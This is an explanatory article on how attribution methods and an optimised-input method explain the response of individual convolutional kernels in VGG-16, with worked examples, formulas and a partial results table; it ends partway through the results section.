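# Explaining deep convolutional kernels: why attribution methods agree on the region but not on the feature

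## What is a kernel, and what would count as explaining it?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that recognises what is in an image. It passes the image's pixels through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of number grids into another, and outputs a score for every category on its list ("husky", "teapot" and so on). LeCun and colleagues introduced the design in 1989 for reading handwritten digits. It became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when such a network won the ImageNet photograph-classification contest by a large margin. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) traces the inspiration to Hubel and Wiesel's discovery of cells in the cat's visual system that respond to lines at one orientation in one small part of the view.

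Most of a convolutional network's computation happens in kernels, small sets of weights that act as pattern detectors. Training sets these weights automatically, adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the network's category scores are right. The result is a network with thousands of detectors and no description of what any of them detects. Researchers have built a range of methods for working out what in an image made a particular kernel respond. These methods tend to agree on which part of the image mattered, but much less on which feature of that part mattered.

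### From pixels to a feature map

A digital photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A kernel (many papers say "filter") is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the kernel over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. It then shifts the kernel by one position and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. This process is called convolution, and the grid of recorded sums is the kernel's feature map. The map has high values wherever the image under the kernel matched the weights.

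D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example small enough to check by hand. Each row of the image runs white, black, white, with 1 for white and 0 for black. The kernel has two weights, 1 and −1, so at each position it subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one. The first two lines below come from the textbook, and the other two take the same row through the next two steps of a typical network.

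```
image row         1   1   0   0   0   0   1   1
feature map         0   1   0   0   0  -1   0
after ReLU          0   1   0   0   0   0   0
after pooling         1       0       0
```

The output is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white changes to black, and −1 where black changes to white, so the kernel detects vertical edges. Turning the image on its side makes every output 0, because the edges are now horizontal. The textbook's next step is to discard the two weights and train a new kernel from random values, using only the image and the desired output. After ten rounds, one run reached weights of 1.04 and −0.93. Real networks are trained on the same principle, but with category labels for the network's final output instead of a desired output for each kernel.

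ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: f(x) = max(0, x). In the example, it removes the black-to-white edge and keeps the white-to-black one. ReLU is the reason a deep network can compute more than a weighted sum of pixels, and it causes much of the difficulty in explaining the network.

Max-pooling shrinks the map by dividing it into small windows and keeping only the largest value in each. The last line of the example pools the values in pairs, with the seventh left over. The output keeps the 1 but not its exact position, so an edge one step to the left would have given the same output.

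A layer applies many kernels to the same input, and each kernel produces its own feature map, or channel. The next layer takes all of these maps as its input, so its kernels have depth as well as height and width. Most of the experiments on this subject use VGG-16, a network from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. It has 4,224 kernels in thirteen convolutional layers, which are grouped into five blocks. A max-pooling step follows each block, and three further layers at the end turn the last maps into category scores. Every kernel is 3 positions wide and 3 high. In the first layer, the input is the three colour grids, so each kernel has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and a bias. The input to the last convolutional layer is 512 feature maps deep, so each kernel there has 4,608 weights.

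### How much of the image one response depends on

A response in the first layer of VGG-16 depends on a patch of the image 3 pixels wide. A response in the second layer depends on a 3 × 3 group of first-layer responses, whose overlapping patches together span 5 pixels. The part of the image that can affect one position in a feature map is called that position's receptive field. It depends only on the architecture, so you can calculate it without running the network.

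The calculation needs two running quantities: the receptive field width r, and the spacing j, which is how many image pixels separate neighbouring positions in the current map. Both start at 1. A layer whose window is k wide and moves s positions at a time (its stride) changes them as follows:

r (new) = r + (k − 1) × j

j (new) = j × s

Le and Borji (2017) derive the same rule in slightly different notation in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*. In VGG-16, the convolutions have k = 3 and s = 1, and the pooling steps have k = 2 and s = 2. The first two convolutions increase r from 1 to 3 and then to 5. Pooling increases it to 6 and doubles the spacing, so each convolution in the second block adds 4 pixels instead of 2, giving 10 and then 14. Pooling again gives 16 with a spacing of 4, and the third block's convolutions increase r to 24, 32 and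 40. Pooling then gives 44, and the fourth block increases r to 60, 76 and 92. After pooling to 100, the fifth block increases it to 132, 164 and 196. Yu and colleagues list these values for the network. The table gives the last convolutional layer of each block for the standard input image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Block | Kernels in the layer | Feature map, positions | Spacing, pixels | Receptive field width, pixels | Share of image width |
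|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 | 2% |
| 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 | 6% |
| 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 | 18% |
| 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 | 41% |
| 5 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 | 88% |

The growth is very uneven. The three convolutions of the last block account for 96 of the final 196 pixels, and the two in the first block for 4. By the end, a kernel that still has only a 3 × 3 window on its own input can draw on most of the photograph. (Near the border, part of the receptive field falls outside the image, on the rim of zeros that VGG-16 adds so that convolution does not shrink the maps.)

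Published receptive field sizes for VGG-16 can look inconsistent for two reasons. First, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give 212 pixels, which is the width after the fifth pooling step rather than at the last convolution. Second, Le and Borji call the quantity in the table the "effective" receptive field, a term that others reserve for the smaller central area where most of the influence lies. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this area takes up only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

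### Why the weights of a deep kernel cannot be read

Looking at a kernel's weights is the obvious way to find out what it detects, and this works fairly well in the first layer. The input channels in that layer are red, green and blue, so the weights form a small colour picture of the pattern the kernel matches. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, point to AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, whose 96 first-layer kernels are each 11 pixels wide, large enough for a person to make out a pattern. Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, printed the first-layer kernels of a network they had trained to recognise LEGO bricks. They found thin-line detectors, rough edge detectors and many kernels of nearly uniform colour, which makes sense for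 telling bricks apart. VGG-16's kernels have only nine cells, so they show less detail, but a kernel with positive green weights and negative red and blue ones still clearly detects green.

This stops working at the second layer, where the channels no longer stand for colours. Cian and colleagues printed their second-layer kernels too, mainly to show readers that they can't be interpreted by eye. Suppose that a kernel in the fifth block has a large positive weight on channel 37 of the layer below. This tells us only that the kernel responds more when channel 37 is active at that position. To know what the kernel detects, we would also need to know what channel 37 and the other 511 channels detect. Some researchers have tried putting a picture of the input that most activates each channel next to the weights that refer to it. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since those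 pictures can be hard to interpret themselves.

A deep kernel's weights cannot be reduced to a single picture in pixels. In a network made only of convolutions they could be, because a chain of convolutions is itself one large convolution. Multiplying the weights through, layer by layer, would give each deep kernel one colour picture as wide as its receptive field. ReLU and max-pooling prevent this because the image determines which responses ReLU sets to zero and which position supplies the maximum in each pooling window. The weights can still be multiplied through for a fixed image, but the result applies only to that image and to one position in the feature map. A different photograph activates different units and gives a different picture, so any explanation of the kernel has to use images.

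### Explaining a category and explaining a kernel

Most explanation methods were originally designed to explain why a network chose a category, rather than to explain a kernel. They start from one number, such as the score for "wolf", and usually produce an attribution map, an image showing how much each pixel or region contributed to that score. In the best-known case, retold by Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, researchers deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves always stood in snow and the huskies never did. The classifier distinguished the two with good accuracy, but when it mistook a husky for a wolf, the attribution map highlighted the snow.

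Many of the same methods can start from a kernel just as well as from a category score, but the task changes. The target is now a whole feature map (14 × 14 responses in VGG-16's last block), so the researcher has to choose whether to explain the strongest response, the sum or the entire pattern. The explanation also no longer covers the layers after the kernel. A kernel may respond strongly to a husky's fur in a photograph that the network labels based on the snow, so a good explanation of the kernel can be a poor explanation of the label, and vice versa.

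Checking an explanation of a kernel is also harder. In the wolf example, the researchers had planted the snow, so they knew what a correct explanation should find. For kernels, Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* that there is no ground truth for what a given kernel represents. It also matters whether the claim being tested is global or local. Cian and colleagues define global explanations as those that describe the model whatever the input, and local ones as those that concern a single input. "This kernel detects orange" is a global claim, while "The orange of this ball caused this response" is a local one, which can be true even if the kernel responds to something else entirely in other photographs.

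### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

Take an invented case. A photograph of a lawn contains one patch that is orange, striped and round: a ball. A kernel high in the network responds at the ball and nowhere else, and in fact it responds only to the orange. Two other kernels in the same layer respond at the ball as well, one because of the stripes and the other because of the round outline. On this photograph all three produce much the same feature map. Editing the photograph would separate them:

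| What is on the lawn | Orange kernel responds | Stripe kernel responds | Round-outline kernel responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange striped ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Blue striped ball | no | yes | yes |
| Plain orange ball | yes | no | yes |
| Orange striped box | yes | yes | no |

Localisation means showing where in the image the evidence for a kernel's response lies. An attribution map that highlights the ball does this correctly for all three kernels, but it doesn't distinguish them. Specificity means also showing which feature at that location drives a particular kernel. For the first kernel, a specific explanation would identify the colour orange and exclude the stripes and the outline.

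Zhuang and colleagues note that enlarging the feature map to the size of the image is enough to find the active region, without any explanation method. The location is approximate, because neighbouring cells in the last block are 16 pixels apart and each draws on an area up to 196 pixels wide. Zhuang and colleagues also warn against concluding that whatever is visible in the region caused the response, because colour, texture and shape usually occur together and some of them may be driving other kernels. The LEGO network shows this problem in practice. In most of its feature maps, every brick in the picture lit up with similar strength, which Cian and colleagues tentatively attribute to the bricks' similarity and to short training. Such maps locate the bricks but don't show what distinguishes one kernel from another.

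The invented kernels are simpler than real ones. A real kernel may respond only when orange and stripes appear together, or it may respond to several unrelated things. In either case, no single word would describe it correctly.

Zhuang and colleagues tried to identify the feature a kernel detects, as well as the image region it responds to. They compared three established attribution methods with their own, which adjusts an image until it reproduces a chosen kernel's feature map while keeping the activations of the other kernels in the layer as low as possible. On VGG-16, they reported that all four methods highlighted largely overlapping regions at higher layers, but that what the methods showed inside those regions was harder to interpret than at lower layers. They also reported that when they fed the resulting images back into the network, only those from their own method produced a feature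 map close to the original. They based the first two findings on their own inspection of example images, and for the third they also took measurements across all five blocks.

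## How do attribution methods trace a deep kernel's response back to the image?

Most attribution methods work backwards through the network. A forward pass first computes the network's responses to a photograph. A backward pass then starts from one response, either a kernel's or a category's, and carries a signal back through the same layers until every pixel has a score.

You first run the image through the network up to the kernel's layer and pick one position in its feature map, usually the one with the strongest response. You then set every other response in the layer to zero, including those of other kernels, and send the remaining one back through the network to the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) starts its deconvolution method this way, and *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) does the same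 for guided backpropagation. The plain gradient starts from the number 1 instead of the response itself, which for a single position changes only the overall brightness of the result. The choice matters more for a whole feature map, because starting from 1 everywhere weights weak responses as heavily as strong ones.

### Going back through convolution and pooling

The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all pass the signal back through convolution and max-pooling layers in the same way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed this for the gradient and deconvolution by writing out their formulas side by side.

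To pass the signal back through a convolution, the method multiplies the signal at each output position by the kernel weights and sends each product to the input that weight connected. If an input fed several output positions, the method adds the products sent back from each. This is the same as flipping the kernel vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the signal.

At a max-pooling step, the whole signal goes to the position that supplied the maximum, and the other positions in the window get zero. The pooled output doesn't include that position, so the method has to look it up in a record from the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call the recorded positions "switches". The forward-pass information that a backward pass reuses consists of these switches and the record of which units were on.

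The edge detector from the textbook example, with weights 1 and −1, is small enough to trace by hand. Its first pooled value was 1, and it came from the second position in the feature map, which covers the second and third pixels. The signal goes to that position and spreads to the two pixels through the two weights:

```
image row             1   1   0   0   0   0   1   1
gradient              0   1  -1   0   0   0   0   0
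pixel × gradient      0   1   0   0   0   0   0   0
```

The gradient is a measure of sensitivity. Brightening the second pixel would raise the response, and brightening the third would lower it by as much. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues justify the method with a linear approximation: close to the photograph I, the output behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels,

output(I) ≈ w · I + b

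where w is the gradient at that photograph. A large value in w marks a pixel where a small change would affect the output a great deal. For display, they drop the sign and keep the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, so the two pixels at the edge would look equally bright.

The last line of the example multiplies each pixel by its gradient, which measures the pixel's contribution to the weighted sum rather than the response's sensitivity to it. The third pixel is black, so it contributed nothing, although the response is very sensitive to it.

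### Three rules for the ReLU

The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ only in what they do at a ReLU. Let x be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and g the signal that arrives from above on the backward pass. Each method keeps g under its own condition and otherwise replaces it with zero:

```
gradient                  keep g where x > 0
deconvolution             keep g where g > 0
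guided backpropagation    keep g where x > 0 and g > 0
```

Suppose three units have forward values of −1, 4 and 5 and receive signals of 2, −1 and 3 from above.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value, x | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Signal from above, g | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| The gradient passes | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Deconvolution passes | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 3 |

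Unit 1 was off for this photograph, so it contributed nothing to the kernel's response. The gradient blocks its signal, but deconvolution lets it through, so pixels below an inactive unit can receive credit. Unit 2 was on and lowered the response. The gradient passes a negative signal back towards the image, while the other two methods discard it. Unit 3 was on and raised the response, and all three methods pass its signal unchanged.

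Zeiler and Fergus chose their rule because responses after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of those responses should not be negative either. They also tried the gradient's condition but found the resulting pictures much less clear.

Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation while studying a network without max-pooling, and so without switches. Deconvolution produced recognisable patterns for its first three layers but no sharp structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a low-layer kernel responds to roughly one pattern, which can be recovered from the weights alone. A higher kernel responds to many variants, and no single image activates it most, so a usable visualisation needs information from a particular image. Guided backpropagation gets that information from which units were active.

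To compare the methods on equal terms, they then replaced the network's strides with 2 × 2 max-pooling after training, so that the methods had switches to use. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvolution failed completely without them. They acknowledge that adding pooling after training may have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network trained with pooling from the start. Much of the structure in a deconvolution picture therefore seems to come from the switches, which depend on the photograph as much as on the kernel.

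Guided backpropagation maps look clean because they have many more zeros than gradient maps. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if a path connects it to the chosen unit on which every ReLU was on and every step had a positive effect. Few pixels meet this condition, and it also excludes some genuine evidence. Suppose a pixel suppresses a unit that in turn suppresses the kernel. Brightening the pixel raises the kernel's response, and the gradient is positive because the two negative effects multiply to a positive. Guided backpropagation misses this effect because it stops the signal at the unit in between, where the signal is negative.

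Springenberg and colleagues state that neither deconvolution nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Researchers chose the rules for both methods largely by looking at the pictures they produced, and a clearer picture does not necessarily describe the kernel more accurately.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the response among the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the category score, which they call the relevance of the output, and distribute it backward layer by layer, keeping the total constant. To explain a kernel instead, you set the relevance of the chosen position to its response and the relevance of every other position in the layer to zero.

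The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to contributions. If input i has the value x(i), and the weight w(i,j) connects it to unit j, its contribution is z(i,j) = x(i) × w(i,j). The contributions and the bias add up to z(j), the unit's value before the ReLU. Input i then receives from unit j

R(i ← j) = z(i,j) / z(j) × R(j)

where R(j) is the relevance of unit j. An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from them. LRP needs no special rule for the ReLU, since a unit that was off has the value 0, contributes 0 and receives 0.

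Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a unit with no bias, so its output is 5, and the unit's relevance is also 5. Under the basic rule, the first input receives a relevance of 6/5 × 5 = 6 and the second receives −1/5 × 5 = −1.

This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, the output is 0.1, and a relevance of 5 splits into 300 and −295. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a small constant to the magnitude of the denominator, but this loses some relevance. With a constant of 0.9, the same inputs receive 30 and −29.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of the original 5.

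Their other remedy shares relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with adjustable weights for the two groups. Setting the negative group's weight to zero gives the positive-only variant:

R(i ← j) = z⁺(i,j) / z⁺(j) × R(j)

Here z⁺(i,j) is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁺(j) is the sum of these values, plus the bias if it is positive. In the first example the only positive contribution is 6, so its input receives 6/6 × 5 = 5 and the other input receives 0. According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), the most common setting gives the positive group twice the relevance and takes the excess from the negative group.

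| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Double weight on positives | 10 | −5 | 5 |

All three rules preserve the total, so this property alone does not determine the attribution. Bach and colleagues acknowledge this by defining LRP as a set of constraints that several different algorithms can satisfy.

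Sixt and colleagues note that, in a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same map as multiplying each pixel by its gradient, the calculation in the last line of the edge example. The positive-only rule has no such equivalent. It produces smooth maps without negative scores, but these maps tend not to reflect which layer the signal started from.

### Covering parts of the image

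Occlusion needs no backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. They did this for the probability of the correct category, and also for one kernel, by adding up all the responses in its feature map. The score of a patch is the fall in the output when the square covers it:

score(patch) = output(image) − output(image with the patch covered)

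Occlusion measures how the kernel's response changes when part of the image is covered, so it needs no assumptions about how to propagate a signal back through a ReLU. But it is slow. With a square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224-pixel image takes 25 × 25 = 625 forward passes, while a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to check deconvolution. They took the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer and found that its activity fell sharply when a grey square covered the structure shown in the deconvolution picture. They concluded that the picture showed what stimulated the kernel. The test supports the location of that structure more than its details, because the square removes colour, texture and outline all at once.

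Occlusion scores also don't have to add up to the response. Suppose a kernel responds with 1 when the image contains both an orange patch and a striped patch, and with 0 when either is missing. Covering the orange patch removes the whole response, and so does covering the striped one, so each patch scores 1 and the total is 2. If either patch alone were enough for the full response, covering one would change nothing and both would score 0.

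Covering a patch of the image with a grey square assumes that grey represents the absence of a feature. The square also has edges, which an edge-sensitive kernel might respond to. Later methods blur the patch or fill it in with a generated image instead.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM combines a layer's feature maps into one coarse map for a category. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its kernels respond to parts of objects while its maps still show where those parts are.

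The method has two steps. Let A(k) be the feature map of kernel k, with Z positions, and y(c) the score for category c. First, the backward pass runs from the score down to this layer, and the gradients over each feature map are averaged to give the kernel a weight:

α(k,c) = (1/Z) × Σ over positions (i,j) of ∂y(c) / ∂A(k,i,j)

Second, Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

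L(c) = ReLU( Σ over kernels k of α(k,c) × A(k) )

Suppose a layer had only an orange kernel and a stripe kernel, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for some category. Where they respond with 4 and 3, the map would show 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Where only the stripe kernel responds, again with 3, the total would be −0.6 and the map would show 0. The map is as coarse as the feature maps, so Grad-CAM enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

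Grad-CAM weights a layer's feature maps to explain a category's score, y. Selvaraju and colleagues note that y could be any differentiable activation in the network, so it could also be a kernel's response. But if y is the sum of a kernel's responses and the maps come from that kernel's own layer, Grad-CAM returns the kernel's feature map unchanged. This is because y depends only on that map, with a gradient of 1 at every position, so the map gets a weight of 1 and every other map gets a weight of 0. To learn more, you would have to combine the maps of an earlier layer.

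Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. Its fine lines come from guided backpropagation, while Grad-CAM only adds emphasis on one region.

### How researchers classify the methods now

Early classifications grouped attribution methods by how they work. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) put backpropagation, deconvolution and guided backpropagation in one "Deconvolutional" class. These three methods differ mainly in how they pass contributions through ReLU and convolutional layers.

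A more recent survey groups methods by the assumptions behind their scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish four families:

- Shapley methods average what a feature adds to the output over many combinations of the other features.
- Path methods add up gradients along a route from a reference image, such as a black one, to the photograph.
- Gradient and backpropagation methods use a backward pass, and include the plain gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, LRP and Grad-CAM.
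- Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect, as occlusion does.

Sarpong and Commey treat Grad-CAM as a special case within its family because it assigns scores to an intermediate layer rather than to the pixels. They discuss attribution for a model's output, but they allow that output to be any function that returns one number for an input, which includes a kernel's response at one position.

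Gradient and backpropagation methods have different guarantees. Sarpong and Commey compare them on several properties, including completeness and implementation invariance. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output for a reference input. LRP is designed to have this property, except for what biases and stabilising constants absorb, but the plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation lack it. Implementation invariance means that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores. The plain gradient has this property because it depends only on how the output changes with the input. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation lack it because their scores depend on where the ReLUs are in the network.

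Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods rest on different assumptions, a disagreement between them reflects those assumptions and not the model. So a gradient map and a guided backpropagation map of the same kernel can look very different even when both are calculated correctly.

### What the scores mean

| Method | What one score means | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity: how much the response changes for a small change at this point | Pixels |
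| Deconvolution | Signal left after every ReLU has removed negative signals | Pixels |
| Guided backpropagation | Signal left after every ReLU has also removed inactive units | Pixels |
| LRP | Share of the response's relevance | Pixels |
| Occlusion | Fall in the response when a square covers this area | Patches |
| Grad-CAM | Region weight: how strongly this area supports a category | Cells of a feature map |

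These scores are not colours or brightnesses, and none of the methods defines its output as an image to feed back to the network. The edge detector's gradient map, for example, contains 1 at the second pixel and −1 at the third. If we feed this map back as an image, the kernel responds at the edge with 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, twice the original response. Feeding back the map of pixel times gradient gives the original response of 1, but only because the weight happens to be 1. With weights of 2 and −2, the original response would be 2, the second pixel would score 2, and feeding the scores back would give 4.

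To feed an attribution map of a real photograph back to the network, a researcher also has to convert the scores into a range that the network accepts, because the scores can be negative and their scale is unrelated to brightness. Bach and colleagues divide by the largest absolute score and assign colours to the result, which is a convention for human viewers. The attribution methods don't specify how to convert the scores for the network, so any test that feeds maps back to it, such as the one by Zhuang and colleagues, depends partly on the conversion chosen.

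Deconvolution comes closest to producing an image. Zeiler and Fergus call its output a reconstruction and say it resembles a small piece of the original photograph, with structures weighted by their contribution to the response. But they also note that the method involves no generative process. They checked their pictures by covering parts of the photograph, not by running the pictures through the network.

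## What happens when an image is optimised to reproduce one kernel's feature map?

Zhuang and colleagues start from a kernel's feature map and search for an image that produces it. They keep the network's weights fixed and change only the pixels. They run a candidate image through VGG-16, measure how far the layer's responses are from a target, adjust each pixel to reduce the error, and repeat this up to thousands of times. Researchers can feed the resulting image, called an optimised input, back into the network without converting it.

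The optimisation aims to reproduce the chosen kernel's original feature map while keeping the responses of the layer's other kernels as small as possible. In the lawn example, this means keeping the orange kernel's response to the ball and removing the responses of the stripe and outline kernels. The optimised image should then contain little besides orange.

### The three losses

The search minimises a number called the loss. Let X be the photograph and X̂ the candidate image. Kernel j produces the feature map F(j) from X and F̂(j) from X̂, and i is the index of the chosen kernel. Each feature map has W × H positions, and each image has W₀ × H₀ pixels. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and the L2 norm, ‖v‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

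```
preservation    =  ‖F̂(i) − F(i)‖₂  /  ( W × H × ‖F(i)‖₂ )
suppression     =  Σ ‖F̂(j)‖₁  /  ( W × H × Σ ‖F(j)‖₁ )      sums over all j except i
regularisation  =  ‖X̂‖₁  /  ( W₀ × H₀ )

total           =  preservation + α × suppression + β × regularisation
```

The preservation loss is zero when the chosen kernel's feature map exactly matches the one from the photograph. Zhuang and colleagues use the L2 norm here because it is more sensitive to large differences than the L1 norm. Suppose one candidate differs from the map by 1 at four positions, and another differs by 4 at a single position. The L1 norm is 4 for both, but the L2 norm is 2 for the first and 4 for the second. The L2 norm therefore pushes the search most strongly to correct large differences, such as a missing peak.

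The suppression loss adds up the responses of all the other kernels. The L1 norm suits this loss because it allows a few large values among many zeros, and some large values may be unavoidable. For example, if a second kernel also responds to orange, any image that uses orange to activate the first kernel will also activate the second.

The regularisation loss penalises pixel values. Several layers of convolution filter out a lot of noise, so many images that differ only in faint noise give nearly the same feature map. The regularisation loss favours the images without that noise. Its L1 norm lets some pixels stay far from zero while most go to zero.

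The denominators of the first two losses compensate for differences in response strength between layers. Without these denominators, a step size that worked in one block might fail in the next.

The lawn example shows how preservation and suppression work together. Suppose the layer has only the three invented kernels, each feature map has a single position, and the responses to the photograph are 4 for orange, 3 for stripes and 2 for the outline.

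| Candidate image | Responses (orange, stripe, outline) | Preservation | Suppression | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photograph | 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blank image | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain orange ball | 4, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Orange patch without a clear outline | 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the orange patch satisfies both losses. The photograph fully satisfies just the first and the blank image just the second, and these two images have the same total loss.

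This rests on Zhuang and colleagues' stated assumption that every irrelevant feature in the photograph drives at least one other kernel in the same layer. If a feature drove no other kernel, removing it would not change the suppression loss, and only the regularisation loss would favour its removal. The method has more difficulty when a feature drives the chosen kernel and many others, because the suppression loss then penalises the correct answer, and the search may settle on an unusual pattern that drives the chosen kernel alone.

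The total includes no term that compares the candidate's pixels with the photograph's. The two are connected only through the feature maps and, probably, the starting image. The paper doesn't name that image, but a remark about modifying the original input suggests that it was the photograph. The optimised input could therefore contain something that wasn't in the photograph, although Zhuang and colleagues treat it as showing the photograph's own features.

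### The experiment

Zhuang and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They picked four kernels at random from the last convolutional layer of each of the five blocks, and 180 random images from the ImageNet training set for each kernel. This gives 720 kernel-image pairs per block, but only 20 kernels in all, out of 4,224 in the network. In the fifth block, they tested 4 of the layer's 512 kernels. They don't say whether they skipped images that a kernel did not respond to, where the preservation loss would divide by zero.

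They compared their method with deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP, and fed the output of each back to the network. For their own method, they started with a learning rate (step size) of 10 and halved it whenever the loss had not fallen for about 50 steps. Every search settled within 10,000 steps.

The published settings are not enough to repeat the experiment. The weights in the formula are α and β, but the description of the set-up gives values for β and γ, both 1. If both weights in the formula were 1, the printed losses could not have produced the reported results. In block 1, a feature map has 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, so an empty image that activates no kernel has a total loss of 1/50,176. Any image whose absolute pixel values add up to more than 1 has a regularisation loss greater than this. The best solution would then be an almost empty image, which could not reproduce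 the feature map. The actual code probably scaled at least one of the losses differently.

### How SSIM and MSE score an image

The study measures preservation with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that engineers designed for comparing a distorted picture with its original. Here the two pictures are the chosen kernel's original feature map and the map it gives for the explanation image. Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, set out the standard calculation. A small window slides over both pictures, and at each position

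```
         (2 × μx × μy + C1) × (2 × σxy + C2)
SSIM  =  -------------------------------------
         (μx² + μy² + C1) × (σx² + σy² + C2)
```

where μx and μy are the two averages inside the window, σx² and σy² the variances, and σxy the covariance, which is high when both pictures rise and fall in the same places. C1 and C2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. It is 1 only for identical pictures and can fall to −1 when one picture is bright where the other is dark.

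SSIM depends on strength as well as pattern. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* makes this explicit: *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) shows that the brightness and contrast parts of the score depend on relative changes. If the second map has exactly the right pattern at s times the original strength, and the constants are negligible, both fractions in the formula become 2s / (1 + s²), and the score is the square of that:

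| Strength of a perfectly shaped map | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Same as the original | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.64 |
| A quarter | 0.22 |
| A tenth | 0.04 |

This matters for the three attribution methods because their values have no natural brightness. In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling with no biases, the responses are proportional to the input, so an attribution map at a quarter of the right brightness gives a feature map at a quarter of the right strength. This is only approximately true for VGG-16, which has biases. Zhuang and colleagues don't describe how they scaled the attribution maps before feeding them back. A low score could therefore mean that the map produced the wrong pattern, or the right pattern at the wrong strength.

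The window size causes another difficulty. The usual window is 11 positions wide, and the implementation that Baker and colleagues use leaves out windows that extend past the border. In block 1, this leaves 214 × 214 windows to average. A block 5 map is only 14 positions wide, so 4 × 4 windows fit, each covering more than half of the map. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the window, the constants, or whether they enlarged the small maps first. It's therefore hard to know whether a score of 0.79 in block 5 indicates a worse reproduction than 0.90 in block 1.

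SSIM scores aren't percentages. Baker and colleagues compared a map of surface temperatures with a map of zeros and got 0.73. They drew both maps on one colour scale, stretched to include zero, which made the real temperatures look nearly uniform. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) reports unexpected and sometimes undefined results for both real and synthetic images. In the kernel experiment, however, the baselines often scored below 0.25, so the index did not give high scores to everything.

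For the other kernels, the study uses the mean squared error (MSE) between their feature maps and maps of zeros. This is the average of their squared responses, and it is 0 when they are completely suppressed. Unlike the suppression loss, the MSE is not divided by the responses to the photograph, so it depends on how strongly a layer's kernels normally respond. A layer whose responses were all twice as strong as another's would have four times the MSE.

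### The results in each block

The first table gives the SSIM for the chosen kernels, where higher is better. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised input | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.14 | 0.77 ± 0.17 | 0.79 ± 0.25 |
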